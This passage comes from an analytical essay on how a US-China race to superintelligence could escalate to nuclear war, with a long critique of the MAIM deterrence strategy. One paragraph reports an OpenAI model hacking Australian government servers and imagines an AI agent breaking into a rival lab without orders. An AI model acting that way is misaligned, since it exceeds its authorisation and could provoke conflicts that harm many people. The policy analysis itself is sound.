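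*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 about a similar war. Each read one of fourteen versions, which differed in expected American losses and Iranian civilian deaths. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save, but did not depend on that number alone. Saving 8,000 soldiers won more support when it cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000.

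The researchers then asked everyone to choose between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million. Some people who had rejected the smaller strike accepted it as the lesser evil when they saw it beside the larger one. A president could be swayed in the same way if officials presented a nuclear strike on one remote data centre alongside an attack on all of a rival's nuclear forces, which would make the first look moderate.

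Neither Iran nor al-Qaeda has nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from these experiments about support for attacking the United States or China. The Washington Monthly made this point about North Korea, which could retaliate against American troops and allies. It also noted that the generals in Sagan and Valentino's story gave no advice, whereas in a real crisis experts would probably speak out against using the weapons. In experiments in the United States and India that Lawfare described, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even when another country carried it out, but again none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

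A study of Russians is better evidence for an AI crisis than the Iran surveys because it asked about nuclear-armed opponents. The Peace Research Center Prague reports that support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine, and that Russians remained averse to using them. Years of nuclear threats from Russian politicians and commentators had apparently not made the public more willing, though people in wartime Russia may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

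Officials would make the decision, and their views may differ from the public's. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) suggests that they differ partly because most people know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them. If so, the survey results overstate the danger, and avoiding nuclear war depends on the restraint of a fairly small number of people. But officials may also listen to the public. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees significantly more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons.

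Sagan and Valentino have since studied which arguments reduce the public's support for nuclear use. In their 2025 experiment, people read arguments for and against it together, as they would in a real debate. CISAC reports in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that most arguments had little effect once people had heard the reply. Legal and moral objections reduced support much less than the practical warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies later. A government that was sure a rival's superintelligence would soon end its independence would have much less reason to worry about precedents.

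## How a limited attack could grow into nuclear war

A nuclear war over superintelligence could start with an attack that nobody expected to escalate that far. A government that would never order a nuclear strike might still hack a rival's training run, and each side might then respond to the other's last attack with a slightly more severe one.

Suppose the United States is a few months from superintelligence and China is behind. In the invented sequence below, each government has an understandable reason for every step it takes.

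1. Chinese hackers corrupt a training run at an American AI company, hoping its engineers will blame ordinary faults. The engineers find malicious code.
2. China denies responsibility. American intelligence agencies think China probably did it but disagree about how sure they are. A private security firm blames China in public, and Congress demands a response.
3. The president fears that the next attack will cost the United States its lead. American cyber units have nothing ready that would do enough damage quickly, so the president orders cruise missile strikes on two Chinese data centres.
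4. China fires conventional missiles at an American air base in the Pacific. To reach more data centres, American aircraft bomb Chinese radars, air defences and command posts. China attacks the satellites that help those aircraft.
5. Some of these systems also serve nuclear forces. China moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases so that they will survive. American satellites see them leave, and the United States raises its own nuclear alert.

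Neither government wanted a nuclear alert when the hackers began, and each could truthfully say it was responding to the other.

Sabotage is the least surprising step in the escalation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race as a series of moves by the two countries. In the model, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable. Moving from hacking to missiles is much less likely, because governments have almost never done it.

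The United States would also have trouble stopping after hitting two data centres. Most of the rival's AI industry would still be working, and its government would be angrier and better prepared. The United States would have to accept that or attack more targets. RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

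### Working out who attacked

The president in this scenario might be wrong to blame China. Russia, a criminal group or an insider could have planted the code. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI would make large-scale deception easier, including by third parties, and a third country might welcome a fight between the two leading countries.

An AI system might carry out the attack on its own. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert uses the incident to argue that an AI system could start a war nobody wanted. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory on its own, officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe it had acted without orders.

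The same difficulty arose in an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, in which participants acted as senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it. A scenario republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a cyberattack that cuts off heating for millions of Americans in winter. Private security firms publicly blame Russia before the intelligence agencies reach a judgement. A president in that position would face pressure to act on an accusation the government had not confirmed.

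### Choice, misunderstanding and accident

Strategists distinguish several ways for a conflict to grow. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, gives a standard set of definitions.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly raises the level of violence because it expects to gain something or to avoid losing. The American missile strikes in the scenario are deliberate escalation, as would be a nuclear warning shot by a government that is losing the conventional war.

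Inadvertent escalation happens when a government deliberately does something without realising that its opponent will see it as crossing a line. For example, an American commander might bomb a Chinese radar to protect pilots. If Chinese officers need that radar to warn them of a nuclear attack, they may conclude that one is coming. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, gives an example from a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

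Accidental escalation starts with something no leader ordered, such as a false alarm, a strike on the wrong building or an officer acting alone. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had picked the building, thinking it was a Yugoslav arms agency. Many Chinese people still do not believe it was a mistake. Similar mistakes would be easy to make in a campaign against data centres, many of which look like ordinary warehouses.

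Thomas Schelling described how a government might deliberately use the risk of losing control, and called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that puts its nuclear forces on alert to make its rival back down chooses how much risk to create, but not whether war follows.

Small daily risks add up during a long standoff. If an alert carries a 1% chance of nuclear use each day, and the days are independent, the chance over two weeks is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%. At 3% a day, it is about 35%. These daily risks are invented, and nobody, including the governments involved, knows the real ones.

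Time pressure makes misunderstandings and accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues are particularly worried about a crisis in which officials must handle huge streams of AI-generated data and may rely too heavily on an AI's judgement. They cite Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, who thinks an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the human officials avoided.

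### When conventional and nuclear forces share systems

Conventional and nuclear forces often use the same radars, satellites, communications and bases. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that it gives a state fighting a conventional war reasons to attack systems its enemy needs for nuclear war. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and help defend against conventional ones. China might disable them so that its conventional missiles could reach an air base. The United States would then have to consider whether a nuclear attack would follow.

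Acton describes three dangers. A state that loses its warning satellites may wrongly infer that its enemy is preparing a nuclear attack. It may fear that its own nuclear forces will soon be destroyed or cut off, and use some of them while it can. Or, if it had planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch, it may decide that it has to act before it loses the ability to do so. The 2018 American nuclear policy review gives reason to take the first danger seriously, because it listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

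Air gaps can protect nuclear command from disabling cyberattacks, as IAPS argues, but they don't make a radar any harder to bomb.

AI could add another kind of entanglement, because the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which also run large AI data centres. An attack meant to stop a training run might therefore also disrupt military work. There is no public sign that American nuclear launch orders depend on commercial data centres, but officers who suddenly lost several networks might not know at first what the attacker was targeting.

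Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She examined how much an American conventional campaign would damage China's nuclear forces and what Chinese leaders would think the United States was trying to achieve. American forces would have strong reasons to sink submarines and to attack missile launchers, air defences and command networks, some of which might be nuclear or support nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American forces trying to protect Guam by destroying these missiles would also destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal.

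Talmadge concluded that Chinese nuclear escalation was a significant risk. She worried mainly that China's leaders would see the campaign as the start of an attempt to disarm them, even if most of their nuclear weapons had survived. They might then consider limited nuclear use the least bad option.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang disagrees in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), accepting that a major conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake but calling the risk extremely low. He expects China's nuclear forces to survive unintended conventional attacks and its leaders to keep at least emergency contact with them. China's command system is also highly centralised and gives priority to preventing unauthorised launches. China's arsenal has more than doubled since Talmadge wrote, which supports Wu's view that its forces would survive. However, his argument is less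 reassuring if China's leaders fear that superintelligence might soon let the United States find every launcher.

A strike on two data centres is in one respect safer than the wars Talmadge studied, because it need not damage any nuclear forces. But Chinese leaders would probably see American aims as very threatening. The United States would have used force to keep its lead in a technology that its own officials say will decide the balance of power, and its assurances that it wanted nothing more would be hard to believe. The danger would grow quickly if American aircraft then had to bomb air defences to reach sites farther inland.

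### Hu Xijin's reply to the CNAS report

The CNAS report and Jacob Stokes's remarks about striking Chinese data centres provoked an angry response in China. The nationalist news site Guancha covered them in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026; roughly, "'Utterly reckless': American think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres"). It accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but thought that even discussing such strikes in public would poison the atmosphere.

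Hu Xijin went further the next day. According to 蕃新聞, he argued that Stokes's ideas deserved attention because Stokes had worked on national security in the White House. He wanted China to treat a strike as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as military bases and the American mainland. He also urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final trump card in a military confrontation with the United States, but he did not call for nuclear retaliation.

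Hu said he was not hoping for war, and that only the prospect of extremely severe consequences would deter an American attack. This is deterrence by punishment, and it may deter an American president who thinks China would not retaliate for a limited strike. But if the United States struck anyway, Chinese leaders who wanted to respond mildly would have to explain why they were doing less than a famous commentator had demanded.

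Hu is a commentator, not an official. He stepped down as editor of the *Global Times* in 2021, and in 2024 he posted nothing on social media for about three months, reportedly because the authorities disliked one of his posts. His article is therefore weak evidence of what China's government would do, but better evidence of what many patriotic readers would expect.

China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland, but it might not need many. Kim and Colby warned in *No Sanctuary* (2023) that even a small, well-targeted Chinese strike on an unprepared United States could be devastating. Colby now runs policy at the Pentagon, so at least one senior American official takes the possibility seriously. The Pentagon reported in 2023 that China might be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. American radars could track such a missile but could not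 show whether its warhead was nuclear.

### Crisis simulations

Nobody has fought a war over an AI project, so researchers use games to study how people might behave in one. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a simulation built by RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants played American national security officials facing a crisis on the way to AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to shorten normal procedures. Beliefs about the technology therefore seem to affect both whether people act and how quickly.

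The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an earlier set of crisis simulations in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games as a randomised trial that varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI made no observable difference to the players' strategy. But they were thinking of AI as one more military tool, at a time when few officials took superintelligence seriously.

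Such games cannot be used to estimate how likely a war is. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks found that games are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and that most games that call themselves analytic do not adequately measure statistical significance. Another essay in the same magazine argues that a game played once or twice is useful for learning how and why players reach their decisions. One session of Swaine's simulation cannot show how often Americans and Chinese would misread each other, but it does show that experienced people can do so even when neither team wants a war.

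### Cyberattacks have rarely led to military retaliation

Governments have put up with very damaging cyberattacks. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States replied with sanctions and criminal charges. North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 and Russia's long intrusion into American government networks in 2020 also led to sanctions. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that governments show this restraint because cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often temporary, and secrecy makes it easier for both sides to do nothing.

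States can also use cyberattacks in place of force. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump approved air strikes but called them off at the last minute. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

The usual counterexample is weak evidence of whether one nuclear power would start a war with another over a hacked computer. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, and Hamas could not threaten Israel with anything comparable.

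This record is good evidence that a single act of sabotage against an AI project would not lead to missile strikes, but weaker evidence about a campaign that seriously threatened to stop the project. None of the earlier attacks put at risk something the victim thought would decide its place in the world. Attackers have also probably avoided operations they expected to provoke a war, so past responses were mild partly because the attackers were cautious. A trailing state with only weeks left to stop its rival would have less reason to be cautious.

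### Nuclear powers have fought without using nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have attacked each other's territory several times. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. In 2019, however, India bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory, and Pakistan responded with air strikes. In 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their disputed border, mostly with clubs and stones, because agreements restrict firearms there.

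The most serious case is the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. India fired missiles into Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Over four days, both sides used drones and missiles and hit each other's air bases. India's targets included Nur Khan, an air base near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had taken place. A ceasefire began the same day.

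Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but its attacks on Russia test entanglement even more directly. In May 2024 its drones damaged a Russian radar that warns of nuclear attack, and American officials were worried enough to raise it with Kyiv. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

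These cases show that a conventional strike on a nuclear power, or even on parts of its nuclear forces, does not automatically lead to nuclear war, so we should doubt any account in which one bomb on a data centre leads straight to a nuclear exchange. But India and Pakistan could each claim success and stop, and Russia never had reason to think that Ukraine could disarm it. Fighting over a superintelligence project would be harder to end. If the project survived, the trailing state would still face the danger that made it attack. If the strikes worked, the leading state would have lost something it might think it could never regain.

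### A crisis over Taiwan

The situation would be different if the AI dispute coincided with a crisis over Taiwan. A Chinese blockade could slow American AI development by cutting off the island's chip factories, without attacking the United States. But it would have little effect unless the race lasted another year or two.

During a Taiwan crisis, officials would also find it much harder to treat sabotage as an isolated act. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a simulated Chinese cyber campaign against American ports, designed to buy time while Washington tries to mobilise. American leaders have to work out whether Beijing is "signaling, preparing for war, or beginning an attack". Sabotage of a training run in the same week would look like part of the same plan, even if different Chinese officials had ordered it for different reasons.

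Military forces would already be close together and on alert. If fighting began, both sides would attack missiles, submarines, satellites and command networks for reasons unrelated to AI, so the conditions that worry Acton and Talmadge would exist from the first days. China would also have more at stake than in a dispute over software, since its government regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) added nuclear weapons to a wargame about an invasion of Taiwan and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing so badly that the Chinese players feared for the Communist Party's rule. Offering China a way to back down without humiliation did more to prevent nuclear use than American nuclear threats did.

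The table gives an invented probability for each event in the scenario from the start of this section. Each probability assumes that the events above it have happened, and the last row gives their product.

| Event after China sabotages the training run | AI dispute alone | During a Taiwan crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States discovers it and blames China | 60% | 80% |
| It bombs Chinese data centres in response | 10% | 40% |
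| The fighting reaches shared air defences, satellites or command systems | 50% | 80% |
| A nuclear alert follows | 50% | 70% |
| One side uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 15% |
| All of these happen | 0.15% | 2.7% |

The chance of nuclear use is about eighteen times higher in the Taiwan column, although no single probability rises more than fourfold. Starting with bombs instead of sabotage also raises the chance. With the other numbers unchanged, a conflict that begins with an air strike on data centres has a 2.5% chance of ending in nuclear use outside a Taiwan crisis and an 8.4% chance during one. A government that only wanted to delay a training run would take a far greater risk by acting while American and Chinese warships were facing each other in the Taiwan Strait.

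## Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project

A government might hesitate to begin an AI project that its rivals would want to sabotage if the sabotage could start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this idea, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

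Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that states will try to disable a rival's bid for superintelligence, because they would fear domination if it succeeded and an uncontrolled AI if it went wrong. They say states also have the means, since frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that most AI companies have lax security, and they think a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

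The original paper presents MAIM as already describing relations between the great powers, since they have both the motive and the means for sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote more cautiously that they expected it to "become the default regime". The cautious version is easier to defend, because no government is known to have threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project, and Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to think in these terms yet.

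### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. In both cases each side stays vulnerable and knows it, but the attack comes at a different point and has a different purpose.

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What provokes the attack | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
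| What the attack is for | Retaliation | Stopping the project |
| What each side needs | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | Ways to see and disrupt the rival's project |
| What would undermine it | A successful disarming strike | A project that is hidden, well protected or very fast |

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. They call MAIM preemption, though by the usual definitions it is closer to prevention, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

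The comparison with Iran looks less encouraging now that Iran has apparently kept most of its enriched uranium through a second war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think keeping MAIM stable will take work. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, so a mild attack does not look like the start of a war. They would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Transparency and inspections would help rivals distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. They also want states not to harden their AI projects, since a project that nobody can disrupt looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these arrangements would last some years, until states can build a deterrence regime that is easier to verify.

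### Sabotage without restraint

MAIM predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that knowing this would stop them from making such a bid. The first prediction could be true even if the second is false.

In tabletop exercises that David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on with their AI projects at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small, and players do not have to live with the consequences. Still, two governments could plausibly spend years damaging each other's projects without either deciding to stop.

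In his review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

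By the same figures, there is a 42% chance that China carries out such an attack. This includes a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which leaves a 25% chance that it attacks and the United States backs down. These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to each would move the result a lot. If all three estimates were 80%, for example, the chance of an attack that leads to restraint would be 51%.

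Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper doesn't clearly separate predicting MAIM from recommending it. A reply beneath their essay accepts that this could have been clearer. It says that AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage, and that the paper recommends keeping them vulnerable as the technology changes.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

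A state cannot respond correctly to a rival's project if it does not know about the project or misjudges its progress. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design that let China pull far ahead with the chips it already had.

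Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on measuring chips, data centres and computing power. Better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data can matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025. AI development is also spread across many companies and sites, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to lie about its progress.

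Spying to fill these gaps creates another problem, because an agent who reports on a project can also steal from it. Arnold worries more about a spiral of fear, in which a government that thinks its rival suspects a breakthrough and is about to attack may attack first, even if neither has made a breakthrough. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had predicted a similar "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" earlier in 2025, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*.

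Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government can misread its rival without a doctrine. But a doctrine can affect how officials respond to an ambiguous report. A cyber command that has prepared sabotage for this situation will probably find it easier to act on weak evidence than one that has not.

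The original MAIM paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they no longer had to depend on spies. Abecassis points out that this is circular. A state's threat to sabotage dangerous projects has little force if the state cannot tell which projects are dangerous, and it needs the inspections to find out. It could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. He calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

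Governments might still accept inspections if they feared racing without knowing a rival's progress more than they feared revealing their own, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Arnold thinks China can probably observe American laboratories more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing open models. China is therefore less likely to miss an American project than the United States is to miss a Chinese one, which makes MAIM more workable while the United States leads.

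### Where to draw the red line

The clearest red line that MAIM's supporters offer is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, such as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that begins, which would give rivals time to act.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. If the recursion went faster than expected, a rival would have to notice it and disrupt it within days or weeks. There may also be no obvious moment when a company crosses the line, because each new model does slightly more of the research than the last. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify a war.

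A company could cross the line without intending to. A model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and developers cannot reliably predict how much better. They may also improve the model after training, so an inspector who tests it once could miss what it can do six months later.

Recent progress supports the salami-slicing objection. The AI Futures Project estimated in November 2026 that AI had already sped up research at Anthropic about 1.7-fold. Fully autonomous research would be a much larger change, but it is unclear what share of the work AI would have to do before a foreign government acted. Setting a threshold for other capabilities is no easier. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that a system superintelligent at cyberattacks or at creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks replied that it would depend.

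Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exactly defined limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which cannot know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft but is still deterred by the uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if talks fail to make the limits clear, a state can use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

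In these examples, both sides know that some acts, such as blacking out the American power grid, would be extreme, even if they disagree about lesser attacks. Governments have no such shared view of automated AI research, which the companies doing it regard as an ordinary way to improve their products. Vague threats work best when both sides already agree about the worst case, so MAIM needs that agreement before it can rely on ambiguity.

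Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily, and there would be more time to correct a mistake, but everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, so they and Abecassis disagree partly about how much to give up before the danger is obvious.

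### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A trailing state may want to sabotage its rival's project but be too afraid to do it. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the threat's credibility. China would have to consider that the United States might treat a very damaging cyberattack as grounds for nuclear retaliation, an option they say the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open. A missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

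The leading state could encourage such doubts by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, much as Hu Xijin urged China to do. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could combine this promise with hardened sites and secrecy about its progress. They call this combination risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

Mazarr and his colleagues add that if the leading state's project succeeds before a rival attacks it, the project could then stop the attack, which would give that state a reason to hurry. Social norms also work against MAIM at present, because most governments consider it normal to train an AI and outrageous to bomb a data centre.

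Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI projects, and that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already part of a cyber command's job. Some sabotage might work even if it did little physical damage. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American training run. Even if the claim were false, the United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work.

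These replies are convincing for espionage and covert sabotage but much less so for missiles. However, a saboteur that stays hidden may fail to make its threat understood. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. But they also want escalating attacks to show a rival how worried the attacker is. A company that blames faulty chips for a failed training run will miss that warning, and a government that blames the wrong country will misjudge who sent it.

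### Delay or failure

MAIM relies on denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through different kinds of chips run by different organisations, and the operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

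*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a successful deterrence regime would be temporary. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers would find ways to train a model across many smaller sites. Eventually they could surpass the old frontier without a giant data centre that a rival could attack.

MAIM's supporters accept much of this, since they mean MAIM to buy time. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. According to the reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing the model weights also maims a project, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

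Whether delay is enough depends on what the saboteur fears. A state that fears only domination might be satisfied with delaying the project by a few months and stealing the model. For a state that fears losing control of AI, stealing the model makes matters worse, though delay still helps if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that rivals might instead use the time to train AIs to police and outmanoeuvre each other, which could encourage the power-seeking that people fear.

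### What a state gains by stopping

A threat to sabotage a project also has to make stopping look better than carrying on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object in their RAND commentary, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what would change this. Suppose success is worth 1 to the leading state and losing the project is worth 0. If sabotage has probability *p* of stopping the project, and does extra damage worth *c* when it succeeds, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*) − *pc*. The state stops only if the reward for stopping is worth more than that, and the table shows how large the reward has to be.

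| Chance that sabotage stops the project | No extra damage | Extra damage of 0.2 | Extra damage of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.16 | None needed |
| 90% | 0.10 | None needed | None needed |

The first column of rewards illustrates the RAND objection that, if sabotage does no extra damage, even a 90% chance of failure does not deter the state unless it is rewarded for stopping. The saboteur can make up for a weak attack by threatening more damage, but this moves MAIM from denial towards punishment. Abecassis expects that shift because he thinks delay alone would not deter a government that believes it is competing for its survival. He also warns that punishment is more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

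The alternative is to offer a larger reward for stopping. The obvious reward is that the rival stops too, so that neither state has to fear the other's superintelligence. Without that assurance, stopping could be worth less than 0, since the state would have given up its own project while its rival could continue. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own. Abecassis suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

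Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer to the RAND objection is that a state need not give up AI altogether. If rivals threaten only the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the state can choose safer ones and keep most of its programme. They also see threats as a route to cooperation, because states will not trust a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and punish cheating. The first argument is their best, and it would leave a state much better off stopping than losing the project. But it needs a red line that separates dangerous research from the rest, and that line is the weakest part of MAIM.

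### Stopping a project that has already started

MAIM involves both deterrence and compellence. The demand "Do not let your AIs take over the research" is deterrence if the AIs have not yet done so. "Shut down the project" is compellence, which needs a deadline and may require the threatener to hurt its opponent until it complies. Sabotage itself is neither, because it can work even if the victim never changes its mind.

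A government can give in to a threat more easily before it begins a recursion than after. If it hasn't started, it can hold off and say it was being careful. Delaney thinks the United States could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. Once the work is under way, stopping means switching off hardware that cost billions of dollars, with investors and Congress watching. Wildeford and Delaney warn that even negotiating over a Chinese threat might look like giving in to blackmail.

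A deadline also causes problems, because the trailing state has to give its rival enough time to decide and comply. If superintelligence is only weeks away, an ultimatum gives the leading state a reason to finish before the deadline or move the work somewhere safer.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the most famous success for compellence, American aircraft could photograph Soviet missiles leaving the island. A government that switched off a data centre would find it much harder to prove that it had not kept a copy of the model. Khrushchev also received a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for withdrawing his own.

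The two sides may disagree about which kind of threat this is. Rehman and his colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. A trailing state would say it was protecting the existing balance of power, while the leading state would say it was protecting research it had been doing for years. People usually take more risks to keep what they have than to gain something new, so a crisis is especially dangerous when both sides feel they are defending what they have.

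MAIM is therefore most likely to work if governments agree on limits before anyone reaches them. As AI takes over more of the research, the demand gradually shifts from deterrence (not starting something) to compellence (stopping something already under way).

### When only missiles are left

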